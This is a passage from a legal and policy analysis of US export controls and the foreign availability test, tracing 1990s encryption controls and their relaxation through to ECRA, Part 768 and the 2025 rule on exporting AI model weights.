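Even so, the EAA already let a president keep a control for such reasons through a national security override. The President could use it only after officials had found that a comparable product was available abroad. Because Clinton exempted encryption from the whole test, Commerce never had to make such a finding, and opponents of the controls never had one to cite. The government also did not have to publish a reason for each product or start negotiations with the supplier's government.

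An override would also have expired. If a company had filed a claim about a 128-bit product on the day the December rule took effect, Commerce might have started its assessment immediately, met its five-month deadline and found foreign availability. In that case, an override of 18 months, the longest possible, would have ended by the end of November 1998. The Clinton administration did not allow general exports of such products until January 2000, more than 13 months later. If Commerce had instead taken 16 months, its average in the 1980s, the override could have lasted until about the end of October 1999. The exemption may therefore have prolonged these controls by more than a year, or by only a few months.

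An override also would not have been enough by itself, because it applied only to national security controls, and the encryption controls also rested on foreign policy. Section 6(h) had no similar override, so a president determined to keep the controls had a practical reason to exempt them from that section as well.

The exemption's most important effect was probably to protect the bargain over key recovery. The government was using export licenses to change what American companies built, and a successful foreign availability claim would have let a company export without making those changes. This purpose had little to do with whether a particular shipment would harm national security. Clinton did not list it among his grounds for the exemption, although elsewhere in the order he wrote that the controls could include measures to promote key recovery.

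### Did the facts have to stay secret?

The second ground is stronger than it may look, because a ruling on a foreign cipher could reveal what the NSA was able to break, even if Commerce kept its evidence secret. To decide whether the cipher was comparable for the purposes of the control, officials would have had to ask whether the NSA could break it. Suppose a company pointed to a popular Swiss program with a 128-bit key, and the NSA knew of a flaw that let it read the program's messages. If Commerce ruled that the program was not comparable, its users might guess why and switch to another. A ruling that a program was comparable would suggest to its users that the NSA could not read their messages.

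But much of the evidence was public. Anyone could check whether a foreign company sold an encryption program, what cipher and key length it used and whether the company would ship it to a buyer in Brazil. In May 1996, six months before the order, the National Research Council concluded that people could debate encryption policy adequately in public without classified information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. That conclusion makes it hard to believe that no fact about foreign availability could be discussed publicly, although it concerned the policy in general and does not show that officials could have assessed every product without revealing secrets.

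The ordinary procedure could also handle some secret evidence, because Commerce already used intelligence to assess products and had to publish only its decisions. A narrower order could have kept this procedure but let the Secretary withhold evidence or decline to rule on a product when a ruling would reveal the NSA's abilities.

The move to Commerce helps explain Clinton's concern about court review. While encryption was on the Munitions List, Congress had expressly barred courts from reviewing its designation. The emergency powers statute had no such bar. Karn's *Supplemental Brief for the Appellant* (January 1997) noted that the government accepted that the old bar no longer applied, but still argued that courts could not hear his claim that the ruling was arbitrary. Later that month, a three-judge panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the district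 court to consider whether it could now review that claim (*Philip R. Karn, Jr., Appellant, v. U.S. Department of State*, 1997).

The move therefore gave exporters a better chance of getting into court. But Clinton exempted encryption from the foreign availability provisions at the same time, which removed the clearest duty exporters could have asked a judge to enforce. He also specified that the order created no rights that anyone could enforce against the government.

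When the case returned to the district court, the government argued that the threats facing the United States and its ability to deal with them were among its most sensitive secrets. Bass and Cooper replied that only the government's lawyers had argued this and that no official had sworn that Karn's particular case involved such secrets. They accepted that the government could rationally regulate encryption software in general, but offered to prove from public evidence that the exact code on Karn's diskette was available on foreign websites in the same format. This was a clever choice of case because, if the foreign copy was identical, the NSA could break both or neither, so a judge did not need to know whether it could break the ciphers.

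Together, the two grounds left outsiders with no way to challenge the exemption. If an exporter documented a comparable foreign product, the government could answer that exports could still do harm and that the evidence was secret. Clinton may have been right about the harm, but companies, the public and members of Congress without access to the intelligence could not check his claim.

Later court cases did not settle the matter. The district court ordered a hearing in Karn's case, but limited it to whether the diskette and the printed code differed materially as ways to produce a working encryption system. An appeals court came closer in *Junger v. Daley*, brought by a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online. The judges held in April 2000 that source code was protected speech, and that the government would have to show that its controls reduced a real harm "in a direct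 and material way." Evidence that foreigners already had equivalent programs would have been directly relevant to whether the controls did so. But the court sent the case back to the lower court to consider the looser rules that Commerce had issued that January, so the government did not have to answer such evidence in that appeal.

### The bills in Congress

Congress could have replaced the President's judgment with a legal test. Representative Maria Cantwell tried to do this in November 1993, while encryption was still on the Munitions List. Her bill would have moved control of most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department and exempted much mass-market software from licensing. The Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act in the House and the Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade (PROTECT) Act in the Senate followed in 1999 with more support.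 The Congressional Research Service described the tests in both bills.

| Bill | Foreign availability test | Who would apply it | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantwell bill (1993) | A foreign supplier sold encryption hardware of comparable security without effective restrictions | Secretary of Commerce | Cantwell gave up the proposal in July 1994 |
| SAFE Act (1999) | A foreign supplier sold comparable encryption without effective restrictions | Secretary of Commerce | Five House committees approved conflicting versions, and the House never voted |
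| PROTECT Act (1999) | Comparable encryption would soon be available abroad | A board of government and industry members, with the Secretary's agreement | The Senate Commerce Committee approved it, and the Senate never voted |

Cantwell's bill would have required the Secretary of Commerce to allow exports of encryption software to civilian users in any country where foreign banks could already buy software of similar strength from American companies. It did not rely on foreign availability for software. The bill made exceptions for software likely to reach military or terrorist users. Cantwell dropped it after Vice President Al Gore promised her in a letter to study the effects of the controls. The EAA, which the bill would have amended, expired the next month.

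Representative Bob Goodlatte's SAFE Act eventually had 258 cosponsors, more than half of the House. Its test was easier to meet than the EAA's. It did not separately require sufficient quantity, so one foreign seller might have been enough. This makes sense for software, because a company that can sell one copy can usually make a million more at almost no cost. The bill also had no general national security override, though the government could still have blocked exports to terrorist countries, or to a particular buyer if it had substantial evidence of a military or terrorist use.

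Three committees kept the basic approach, though two of them added more reasons to deny exports. The Armed Services and Intelligence committees rewrote the bill to let the President deny any encryption export he considered contrary to national security, without court review. Under the Armed Services version, the President would receive information about foreign availability from an advisory board and from a survey of foreign markets at least every six months, but he would not have to act on it. The Rules Committee was supposed to choose a version for the House to vote on, but the bill went no further.

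Senator John McCain's PROTECT Act would have given the President more control, but it would also have helped exporters sooner. An exporter could have won its case by showing that a foreign product was on sale or soon would be, or that products like its own were already generally or publicly available. If the advisory board found in the exporter's favor and the Secretary disagreed, a court could have reviewed the Secretary's decision. The President could have overridden a finding on national security grounds, without court review. The bill would also have freed products with keys of up to 64 bits from control, regardless of foreign availability. After January 1, 2002, the Secretary could no longer have controlled a product on the ground that it used the government's planned new encryption standard or an equivalent.

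Both bills therefore combined the foreign availability test with a broader relaxation of export controls. The SAFE Act would have freed a wide variety of encryption products for export after a 15-day technical review, whether or not they had foreign competitors. The test mattered mainly for the remaining strong encryption products.

The Clinton administration opposed both bills. In September 1999, while both were pending, it announced much looser controls, which took effect through regulations in January 2000. Congress passed neither bill, and exporters still had no legal right to have foreign availability considered.

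## What did surveys of foreign encryption products show, and did they change policy?

By June 1999, researchers had found 805 encryption products made outside the United States, and at least 167 of them used ciphers stronger than US companies could freely export. Foreign buyers could therefore get strong encryption without an American supplier. But the surveys did not measure how many people used these products, and the government's best argument for the controls was about how widely they were used. When the Clinton administration relaxed the controls in January 2000, the Commerce Department mentioned foreign encryption among its reasons, but it did not concede that foreign products had made the controls ineffective.

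### What the surveys counted

Trusted Information Systems (TIS), a computer security company, ran a continuing survey of encryption products from April 1993 to December 1997, initially with support from the Software Publishers Association, a trade group. TIS's president, Stephen Walker, presented early results to two congressional subcommittees. In January 1996, the Commerce Department announced a study of the foreign market that it had done with the NSA (Commerce Department, 1996). *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a George Washington University report, updated TIS's list of foreign products. In 2016, when governments were asking for ways around encryption in phones and messages, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar tried to repeat the survey in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*.

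| Survey | Who ran or paid for it | What it covered | Foreign products |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIS, 1993 to 1997 | A security company, with a trade group | Hardware and software using cryptography | 656 from 29 countries |
| Commerce and NSA, 1996 | US government | The software market, with an evaluation of 28 products | No comparable count |
| Hoffman and colleagues, 1999 | A university and a software company, with industry funding | Same as TIS | 805 from 35 countries |
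| Schneier and colleagues, 2016 | Two researchers at Harvard and one independent | Hardware and software using encryption | 546 from 54 countries |

The 2016 total was 865 products from 55 countries, including the United States.

Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that lobbied against the controls, paid for part of the 1999 survey. David Balenson, a co-author, worked for the research division of Network Associates, which sold encryption software and so had an interest in looser controls. According to the Congressional Research Service, Network Associates had arranged in 1998 for a Swiss firm to write its own version of Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a 128-bit encryption program, from a published book. A Dutch firm then sold the Swiss version under the PGP name. The arrangement showed how easily a company could get around the controls. The survey listed the products in an appendix, so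 officials could check whether they existed.

The researchers posted requests for information on internet mailing lists, read magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web, where they found most of the new products. They counted chips, circuit boards, smart cards and telephones as well as programs, and free software as well as commercial products. The count covered products using any cipher, including the 56-bit US standard (DES) and manufacturers' own secret designs.

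By June 1999, most of these products no longer mattered much to the dispute. US companies had been able to export 56-bit products to nearly all countries since the previous December, so foreign 56-bit programs competed with American ones that were just as easy to sell. The 167 products with stronger ciphers, about a fifth of the total, were the important ones. At least 123 used Triple DES, the strengthened version of the US standard, and at least 54 used IDEA, a Swiss cipher with a 128-bit key. Some used more than one cipher.

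Even that number was approximate. Hoffman and colleagues counted a product as strong if it used one of five ciphers that allowed long keys, but one of them, Blowfish, also works with keys as short as 32 bits. On the other hand, they left out RC4, which companies in Ireland and Mexico were selling with 128-bit keys.

The surveys were better at finding products than at measuring growth. The 1999 total was 149 higher than TIS's total eighteen months earlier, but some of the additions may have been older products that the researchers had missed. Mexico's count rose from one to six because the researchers discovered a company founded in 1996. The lower foreign total in 2016 doesn't show that the supply had shrunk, either. According to Schneier and colleagues, very few of the 1999 products reappeared in their survey, as one would expect of software after 17 years.

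It is also hard to infer the effect of the controls from the number of foreign products, because a count does not show how much encryption people would have had without the controls. Schneier and colleagues wrote that the 1999 survey had shown that the controls did nothing to reduce the availability of encryption around the world, but a count cannot show that. Controls on American products may increase the number of foreign ones by protecting foreign companies from competition. Brokat, a German company, broke into internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers, and by 1998 it had half of the European market. This is good evidence that American companies lost sales because of the controls, but it also shows that the controls were keeping American encryption out of German banks.

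For software, the number of foreign products matters less than the quality of the best ones. A terrorist group that can download one good foreign program for free does not need 166 others. Another hundred programs may not change what most people use either, if they never look for one.

### The argument that the controls were futile

In *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Wolfe (1998) made a strong case that export controls could not keep good encryption from anyone who wanted it. Wolfe, who taught computer security in New Zealand, argued that a cryptographer needs mathematics, some analytical talent and access to published research, all of which can be found outside the United States.

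Wolfe's best example was IDEA, a cipher developed by Xuejia Lai and James Massey in 1990 and owned by a Swiss company. Cryptographers around the world had studied it, and Bruce Schneier had picked it in *Applied Cryptography* as the most secure cipher of its type. A billion processors, each testing a billion keys a second, would need about ten trillion years to try all its keys. Anyone could download the source code. Wolfe also cited GOST, a Russian cipher with a 256-bit key, which he called at least as strong as DES and probably much stronger.

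Wolfe cited finished products as well as ciphers. The distinction matters because a poorly written program can leak the key of an excellent cipher. Data Fellows, a Finnish company, sold a Windows program that offered a choice of Blowfish or Triple DES, and distributed it in more than 50 countries. Wolfe described it as cheap and easy to use.

Foreign programmers could also strengthen American software. On March 31, 1998, Netscape published the source code of its web browser with the encryption removed, so that the export controls did not apply. Nine Australian and three British programmers had a version with 128-bit encryption ready within fifteen hours. Baltimore Technologies, which had offices in London and Dublin, sold a separate program that sent the traffic of a weak 40-bit export browser through 128-bit encryption.

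Wolfe thought it ridiculous to assume that foreign users would not take such trouble. Criminals in particular had strong reason to find the best encryption available, and people planning murder would not worry about breaking a cryptography law. If the government required a spare key, criminals could encrypt a message with a strong foreign program and then encrypt the result with the approved one.

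This argument is convincing about a careful criminal or a foreign army, but weaker about everyone else. Wolfe acknowledged that more than 80% of the software used outside the United States came from American companies. He cited the figure to argue that foreign encryption worked well alongside that software, and it usually did. But that market share also meant that American companies largely determined what encryption people had unless they sought out something else.

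### The government's replies

On June 10, 1999, the day Hoffman and his colleagues published their survey, the Senate Commerce Committee heard from supporters and opponents of the PROTECT Act. The hearing transcript, *S. 798, the Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade* (2002), contains most of the government's case. Barbara McNamara, the NSA's deputy director, testified that foreign products were often "not as widely used as reported, as secure as advertised," or as easy to use as their makers suggested.

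#### Were foreign products worse?

The evidence for the claim about security came mainly from the study by Commerce and the NSA. When it came out, the Commerce Department said foreign products varied greatly in quality and some gave less protection than advertised. According to Wolfe, the study covered 28 products, 21 of which purportedly used DES, but the public copies had the analysis of foreign systems blacked out. The government may have had good evidence of flaws, but outsiders could not see it. They also could not tell whether those flaws remained in 1999, or whether the 28 products were a fair sample.

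The Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce office that ran the controls and is now the Bureau of Industry and Security, went further in its 1999 annual report to Congress. The report's chapter *Encryption* stated that American encryption was superior on the whole and that claims of widespread foreign availability were inaccurate. It gave no test results, and the same passage cited TIS's total of 656 foreign products.

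Hoffman and colleagues disagreed, judging foreign and American products comparable in quality on average. Network Associates' researchers had bought some foreign products and downloaded many others, but they did not publish test results either, or say how many products they had examined. Wolfe's notes show that the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reported TIS's view that foreign quality seemed comparable. That was an earlier judgment from the same survey, so it does not settle the matter.

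If many foreign products were weak, as the government claimed, the NSA had a reason to keep the controls even though American exporters would still lose sales. The Bureau of Export Administration wrote that few customers, if any, evaluated a product's cryptographic quality before buying it, and that they went by price, features and advertised strength. A bank in Brazil might therefore buy a weak German program labeled "128-bit." The American company would lose the sale, but the control would still serve its purpose because the NSA could read the bank's messages.

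#### Did people use them?

William Reinsch, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, did not dispute that 128-bit products existed abroad. He told the Senate that if they were not yet widely available, they soon would be. He objected that "use is significantly less than the existence of the products."

He gave no figures, and McNamara offered to explain some of her concerns only in a classified briefing. But the other side had little evidence to counter their claims. The *New York Times* article that Senator John Kerry put into the hearing record noted that the university survey offered no evidence of actual use abroad.

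The survey described nine successful foreign companies. One was Check Point, an Israeli company with more than 30,000 registered customers, whose encryption product connected over 17,000 networks. Entrust, in Canada, had more than 800 corporate customers. Foreign encryption was clearly a real business. But these figures do not show how many customers used long keys, since Check Point's products also offered 40-bit and 56-bit encryption. We also can't learn much from them about the militaries, terrorists and drug traffickers whose messages the NSA wanted to read.

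#### Could controls slow the spread of encryption as a default?

Senator John Ashcroft put the futility argument to Reinsch by asking whether a terrorist group could buy encryption from Siemens in Germany and use it to send messages between the Middle East and the United States without breaking American law. Reinsch agreed that it could, and said the policy had never been meant to deal with that. Ashcroft replied that this seemed to be the threat the government kept citing to defend the policy.

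McNamara answered that she was more worried about "ubiquitous" encryption than about a single terrorist with strong encryption, because the government could find an individual solution to an individual problem. Many of the world's communications were still unencrypted in 1999, and the NSA could read them without breaking any cipher, but strong encryption in ordinary American software would change that.

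Reinsch described a related goal. The government hoped that if it steered the market toward products that the authorities could read when necessary, some criminals would use them too, simply because they were the standard. He did not claim that this would work in every case.

The best public evidence that the controls slowed encryption in this way came from people describing the harm the controls did. Hoffman and colleagues reported that Commerce and the NSA had found the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving security in general-purpose software. Wolfe made the same complaint about word processors and network software. James Bidzos, testifying for Americans for Computer Privacy, warned that the authorities could not "continue to delay the world from using strong encryption," which implied that they had already delayed it.

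The opponents' two main arguments were thus somewhat at odds, because the more the controls kept American companies from building encryption into popular programs, the more harm they did but the less futile they were. An opponent could still argue that delaying the spread of encryption was not worth this harm, or that the delay would soon end. According to Hoffman and colleagues, the National Research Council had taken roughly this position in 1996. It concluded that widespread use of cryptography was inevitable in the long run and would do more good than harm, but it recommended relaxing the controls gradually rather than eliminating them. Its experts evidently did not think that foreign products had already made the controls useless.

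Reinsch also argued that foreign availability should not decide whether any technology is controlled. If it did, he said, the government would have to drop its controls on machine tools, computers, chemical weapons precursors and much else. He was exaggerating, because the Export Administration Act already gave foreign availability much of this weight in decisions about machine tools and computers, and few products had left the control list. But he had a fair point about Congress, whose members had spent the past year telling him that foreign availability did not settle the question for satellites and computers.

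### The attempt to control foreign supply

If the government could persuade other countries to control their encryption products, its claim about those products would matter less. In December 1998 it reached an agreement on encryption with the 32 other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor. David Aaron, Clinton's special envoy for cryptography, led the American effort.

Until then, a provision called the General Software Note had let members export mass-market encryption software with no limit on key length. The United States restricted such exports anyway, which put its companies at a disadvantage. Reinsch testified that the note, which dated from 1991, was meant for ordinary personal computer software and had covered encryption by accident.

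The new terms tightened the rules for strong mass-market software but loosened them for much else. Members would control mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits and most other encryption products with keys longer than 56 bits. They dropped controls on weaker products and on some consumer goods, such as DVD players, along with a requirement to report encryption exports to one another.

The Wassenaar Arrangement covered most of the important suppliers. The seven countries with the most products in the 1999 survey, led by Britain, Germany and Canada, were all members. But Israel, which ranked eighth, was not, and the Israeli company Check Point had been the world's leading seller of firewalls in 1997. Estonia was not a member either, and one of its companies, Cybernetica, advertised "Strong crypto. Long keys. No export restrictions."

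A more serious limitation was that members had to control exports of strong products but did not have to refuse them. Reinsch told the Senate that most members, like the United States, allowed some exports above 64 bits. The Bureau of Export Administration acknowledged that members differed in how they licensed mass-market software and treated downloads. A German company might now need its government's permission to sell a 128-bit program in Brazil, but it could still get it. A license requirement also could not remove the free copies of PGP and IDEA already on the internet.

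McNamara called the agreement a success, and in one respect it was, because thirty-two governments had accepted that strong encryption was worth controlling. That was some evidence against the claim that only the US government cared about controlling it. But the university survey came out six months later, too soon to show whether the agreement had reduced the foreign supply of encryption products. Members could also loosen their own rules, and by July 2000 the European Union had adopted regulations that led the United States to loosen its controls again.

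### How much did foreign availability matter in 2000?

The Clinton administration announced the relaxation on September 16, 1999, about three months after it opposed the PROTECT Act at the hearing. The new rules took effect on January 14, 2000. No official statement shows that a survey persuaded the administration to relax the rules, but there is some evidence that foreign competition contributed.

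At the June hearing, McNamara said the administration would review its policy in September and the actions of foreign governments would "clearly" be a factor. Reinsch said officials weighed foreign availability "without question," though he did not want it to be decisive.

The yearly reports to Congress also changed. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) dropped the claim that American encryption was superior and the criticism of industry's claims about foreign products. It recognized the growing use of encryption overseas and the continued development of foreign products, and said that the new policy "responds to international marketplace developments." The policy's aim was to let American industry keep its technological leadership while protecting national security and public safety.

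Officials came to accept that foreign competition threatened American companies, but the bureau did not accept that the controls were futile. The same report stated that they could be very effective, because few countries could make highly sophisticated encryption and those countries generally shared American security concerns. A year later, the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) said that the number of such countries was growing, but that the controls could still be very effective. Both reports repeated Clinton's 1996 determination that exports could do harm even when comparable foreign products existed.

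These statements are not conclusive, because it would have been awkward for the bureau to tell Congress that its own controls did not work. The new rules are better evidence of what officials wanted to keep. Companies still had to submit most strong products for a technical review, report many of their sales afterward, and get a license to sell many of these products to foreign governments. At the hearing, McNamara had objected that the Senate bill would shorten the review to 15 days and end reports on buyers. The new rules allowed 30 days and kept the reports, so the NSA still received some of the information it valued.

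None of these conditions depended on whether a foreign company sold a comparable product. An exporter did not have to show that its 128-bit program had a German competitor, and a sale to a foreign ministry could require a license even if the ministry could buy the same thing from Siemens. Officials mostly distinguished between kinds of buyers, whereas a policy based on foreign availability would presumably have required them to compare products.

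As an exception, companies could sell "retail" products even to foreign governments after a review, if the products were generally available to the public, easy to install and hard for customers to modify. Eligibility depended on whether the American product was widely available, not on whether a foreign one was. The government seems to have accepted that it could not control mass-market software once shops and websites were selling it. From January to September 2000, the bureau reviewed 1,077 strong encryption items and approved 65% of them for export as retail products.

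The administration had other reasons to change course. Online commerce needed encryption, and in July 1998 a custom-built computer that cost about $210,000 had broken a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours. Key recovery, the system of spare keys at the center of the earlier policy, had not caught on. In 1998 Commerce Secretary William Daley called the implementation of that policy a failure, and several countries later relaxed or dropped similar plans. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that encryption source code was protected speech. More than half of the House was sponsoring the SAFE Act. The administration also asked Congress for $80 million over four years to help the FBI deal with encrypted evidence, which suggests that it expected more criminals to use encryption.

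Foreign availability strengthened some of these pressures. Kerry told the June hearing that he had changed his mind because, as strong products spread abroad, it was harder to believe that the United States alone could control the market. He then read out the survey's figures from a newspaper article. The new survey probably didn't change his mind, since he described himself as an original cosponsor of the PROTECT Act, which other senators had introduced in April. But he could use it to explain his position simply. Goodlatte, the SAFE Act's sponsor, had brought the same article.

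Officials most clearly linked a particular policy change to foreign supply in July 2000. The administration announced that companies could export most encryption products to any buyer, including governments, in the European Union and eight other countries as soon as they had notified Commerce. The bureau said it was coordinating American policy with the European Union's new regulations. Officials were responding to what European governments allowed their companies to sell, which mattered more to American exporters than the number of foreign products in a survey.

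## What does current US export law say about AI models available abroad?

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) requires the Commerce Department to have a process for assessing whether foreign products undermine a US control, but it does not require Commerce to lift the control if they do. Commerce still has its old written procedure, Part 768, under which a successful foreign availability claim normally leads to the control being lifted. But Part 768 depends on a repealed statute and covers only national security controls.

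In January 2025, Commerce issued a rule controlling the export of AI model weights. Developers could not have used Part 768 to challenge the control, because Part 768 covers only national security controls and Commerce listed other reasons for this one. The rule did exempt closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, regardless of which country the open-weight model came from. Four months later, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule.

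### From a presumption to a duty to assess

Congress repealed most of the Export Administration Act (EAA) in 2018. The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), which replaced it, has shorter provisions on foreign supply and lets the Commerce Department decide how to respond to a finding that an item is available abroad.

| Subject | EAA, as amended | ECRA |
|---|---|---|
| General policy | The President could not control goods he found to be available abroad, unless going without the control would do harm (section 4(c)) | Unilateral controls on widely available items are generally less effective and should be limited (section 4811(6)) |
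| Assessment | The Secretary had to review foreign supply and decide exporters' claims (section 5(f)) | The Secretary must establish a process for assessing foreign items (section 4813(a)(6)) |
| Effect of a finding | The Secretary could not require a license, unless the President overrode the finding | The process must include "a mechanism to address that disparity" |
| Missed deadline on an exporter's claim | The license requirement ended | No deadline |
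| Controls that the US maintains alone | National security controls expired after six months unless renewed | For emerging technologies, an agency head may decide after three years whether to continue |

Section 4811(6) is part of a statement of policy and gives exporters little they can enforce. It allows unilateral controls that protect "specific" national security or foreign policy interests, and officials can nearly always name such an interest. An exporter might also cite section 4811(11), which lets Commerce use its powers only "in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the statement. Read literally, that would require every control to serve ten paragraphs of aims at once, including military cooperation with NATO allies. Few controls could do so, and a court would therefore probably treat the paragraphs as aims for officials to balance.

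Section 4813(a)(6) is firmer, because the Secretary "shall" establish the process. It keeps two of the old criteria, comparable quality and sufficient quantity. But Congress did not define the "mechanism" for dealing with a foreign substitute. Commerce could lift the control, but it would arguably also be enough to ask the foreign supplier's government to adopt a similar control, or to let US companies sell to selected buyers.

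The new section is broader than the old procedure in one respect. It applies to any item that Commerce controls under ECRA, including items controlled only for foreign policy reasons, and it has no exception for encryption.

Section 4817 covers emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security, and advanced AI seems to qualify. When officials identify these technologies, they must consider how far other countries have developed them, how controls would affect their development in the United States, and how well controls would limit their spread abroad. They must also hold a public comment period.

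Once officials have identified a technology, the State Department must propose that the relevant international groups control it too. If a group does not do so within three years, the head of the responsible US agency may decide whether national security justifies continuing the US control alone. The control therefore continues unless officials end it, which reverses the EAA's default.

Commerce can also control a technology without going through section 4817. It cited its general powers in sections 4812 and 4813 for the January 2025 rule, and asked for comments only after issuing it. Section 4813(a)(15) also lets it notify a single company that it needs a license, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. Neither route specifically requires officials to look at foreign supply first, although under the statement of policy they should consider how controls affect American companies' ability to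 compete.

### Why Part 768 outlived its statute

Part 768 still cites sections 5(f) and 5(h) of the EAA as its legal authority, although Congress has repealed both. The procedure survives because section 4826(a) of ECRA kept the old regulations in force until someone changes or revokes them. Its wording is still mandatory. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), if the Secretary finds foreign availability, he "will decontrol the item for national security reasons" or approve the license, subject to the exceptions for foreign policy and a presidential override.

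An exporter therefore has a better claim under the regulation than under the statute, but the regulation is easier to change. Congress imposed the duty to decontrol in the EAA, so Commerce could not have abolished it while that act was in force. BIS could now rewrite Part 768 to make decontrol optional. It would have to notify two congressional committees in advance, but ECRA exempts it from the usual requirement to seek public comment.

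The repeal probably also removed the penalty for delay. Part 768 repeats the old five-month deadline for publishing a decision on an exporter's claim, but has no provision ending the license requirement if the Secretary misses it. Without that penalty, exporters have little protection against long delays like those common in the 1980s.

The President's override has also lost its legal basis, because Part 768 describes it as a power under the EAA. He may not need it, since ECRA does not require decontrol and BIS could change its own regulation.

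It is unclear whether BIS has carried out an assessment under Part 768 since 2018. The etching machine case ended three years before Congress passed ECRA, so it does not show how Commerce would apply the procedure under that law. Clinton created an exemption for encryption, but as of June 2026 Part 768 had no similar exemption for AI models.

### What could a court review?

Courts can review very little of Commerce's export control decision-making because section 4821(a) of ECRA exempts most of it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that lets people challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary. The EAA contained almost the same exemption (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, 2000).

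Exporters had a better chance of getting judicial review while the EAA had lapsed and the controls rested on the emergency powers statute. The D.C. Circuit (2010) noted that this statute did not mention judicial review and looked to the Administrative Procedure Act instead. ECRA restored the exemption from review under that act. Fergusson and colleagues point out that ECRA has no expiration date, so exporters cannot expect another lapse.

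In *United States of America, Plaintiff-appellant, v. Ognian Bozarov, Defendant-appellee* (1992), the Ninth Circuit nevertheless read the EAA as allowing plausible constitutional challenges and claims that the Secretary had acted completely outside his powers (ultra vires claims).

In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022), a textile company challenged Commerce's restriction on US exports to its spinning mill in Xinjiang, China. Commerce had imposed the restriction because of alleged forced labor. The company argued that ECRA did not let Commerce restrict exports over human rights violations, and that Commerce had broken "clear and mandatory legal limits." The D.C. Circuit upheld a lower court's refusal to suspend the restriction.

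An AI developer would face the same high standard. If Commerce abolished Part 768 without replacing it, the developer would have a fairly strong claim, because section 4813(a)(6) plainly requires a process. But a claim that Commerce had wrongly judged a Chinese model inferior would have little chance of success, because Congress left that comparison to the Secretary, and officials do not usually exceed their powers by judging poorly.

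In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. In *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, Moloney (2025) expects courts to play a larger role in defining what agencies may do, and considers this a particular concern for agencies like BIS, which relies heavily on broad terms such as "national security."

The decision may help exporters less than it seems to. The Supreme Court based it on the Administrative Procedure Act, and ECRA exempts BIS from the relevant part of that law. A company bringing an ultra vires claim also has to show a clear violation, so an ambiguous term like "disparity" would tend to favor the government.

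### How the AI Diffusion Rule treated available models

In the Biden administration's last week, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned advanced chips, but it also created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of AI models trained with at least 10²⁶ mathematical operations. Companies would have needed a license to export these weights anywhere, with exceptions for 18 close partners such as Japan and Britain and for companies based there. The rule put no new restrictions on using the models over the internet.

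BIS used the futility argument to decide which models not to control. It wrote that models trained with fewer operations were already stored around the world and "available from foreign sources," so controlling them "would be ineffective." Because it also expected increasingly powerful models to keep appearing abroad, it limited the control to frontier models.

Two notes to 4E091 narrowed the control further. The first excluded all published weights, so developers could release open-weight models regardless of how much computing power they had used to train them. The second excluded some closed models and was the closest the rule came to a foreign availability test. This exclusion applied to any model "trained utilizing fewer 'operations' than the number needed" to match "the most advanced artificial intelligence model that has been 'published'" under the ordinary export rules.

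Foreign models therefore counted if their developers had published them. BIS did not mention nationality in the note, and a file that anyone may download and share is equally public whether it comes from China or the United States. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly reads the exclusion for published weights as covering China's DeepSeek and Qwen as well as Meta's Llama. A foreign closed-weight model did not count, even if its developer sold access to it worldwide.

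The benchmark differed from the legal test for foreign availability in other ways:

| Question | AI Diffusion Rule | Part 768 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count as substitutes? | Published models from any country, including the US | Foreign models, open or closed |
| What makes them comparable? | Combined results on widely used benchmarks | Function, performance and any attribute relevant to the control's purpose |
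| Who has to act? | The exporter could classify its own model, using official guidance | The exporter files a claim and the Secretary decides |

An American company could thus have freed its competitors' models from the control by publishing a more powerful one. That makes sense if the aim is to stop theft. BIS reasoned that a would-be attacker would have no incentive to steal a closed model's weights when a more powerful model was free to download.

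The reasoning is weaker if the closed model has lower scores overall but is much better at breaking into computer networks. An attacker would then have good reason to steal it, and a combined benchmark score might not show the difference.

Training operations were also an imperfect measure of how good a model was. Suppose that matching the best published model would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations using the most efficient published methods. A company that trained a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations could have exported its weights without a license, even if secret improvements had made its model better than the published one. BIS wrote that closed-weight developers had such improvements. A less efficient company that used 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train a worse model would have needed a license.

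The second note probably exempted no models in January 2025. 4E091 covered only models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than that, so matching the best one would presumably have taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The exemption would have become useful only as open-weight models improved.

In May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of the AI diffusion rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind and replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

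### If a developer filed a claim

Suppose Commerce again controlled the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. An American company applies to send its model's weights to a data center in Brazil, and BIS refuses. A Chinese developer has posted the weights of a model that the American company considers just as good.

The company would first have to check the official reason for the control. The AI Diffusion Rule controlled model weights for regional stability and anti-terrorism reasons, and Part 768 does not cover either one. If Commerce used the same reasons again, the company could still write to BIS and cite section 4813(a)(6), which covers all controlled items, but there would be no established procedure for doing so. Commerce's choice of reason therefore determines whether exporters can use Part 768.

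If Commerce had listed national security as a reason, the company could file a foreign availability submission with BIS in Washington. It would have 90 days from the refusal to contest it, but could challenge the control as a whole at any time.

#### What would the company have to show?

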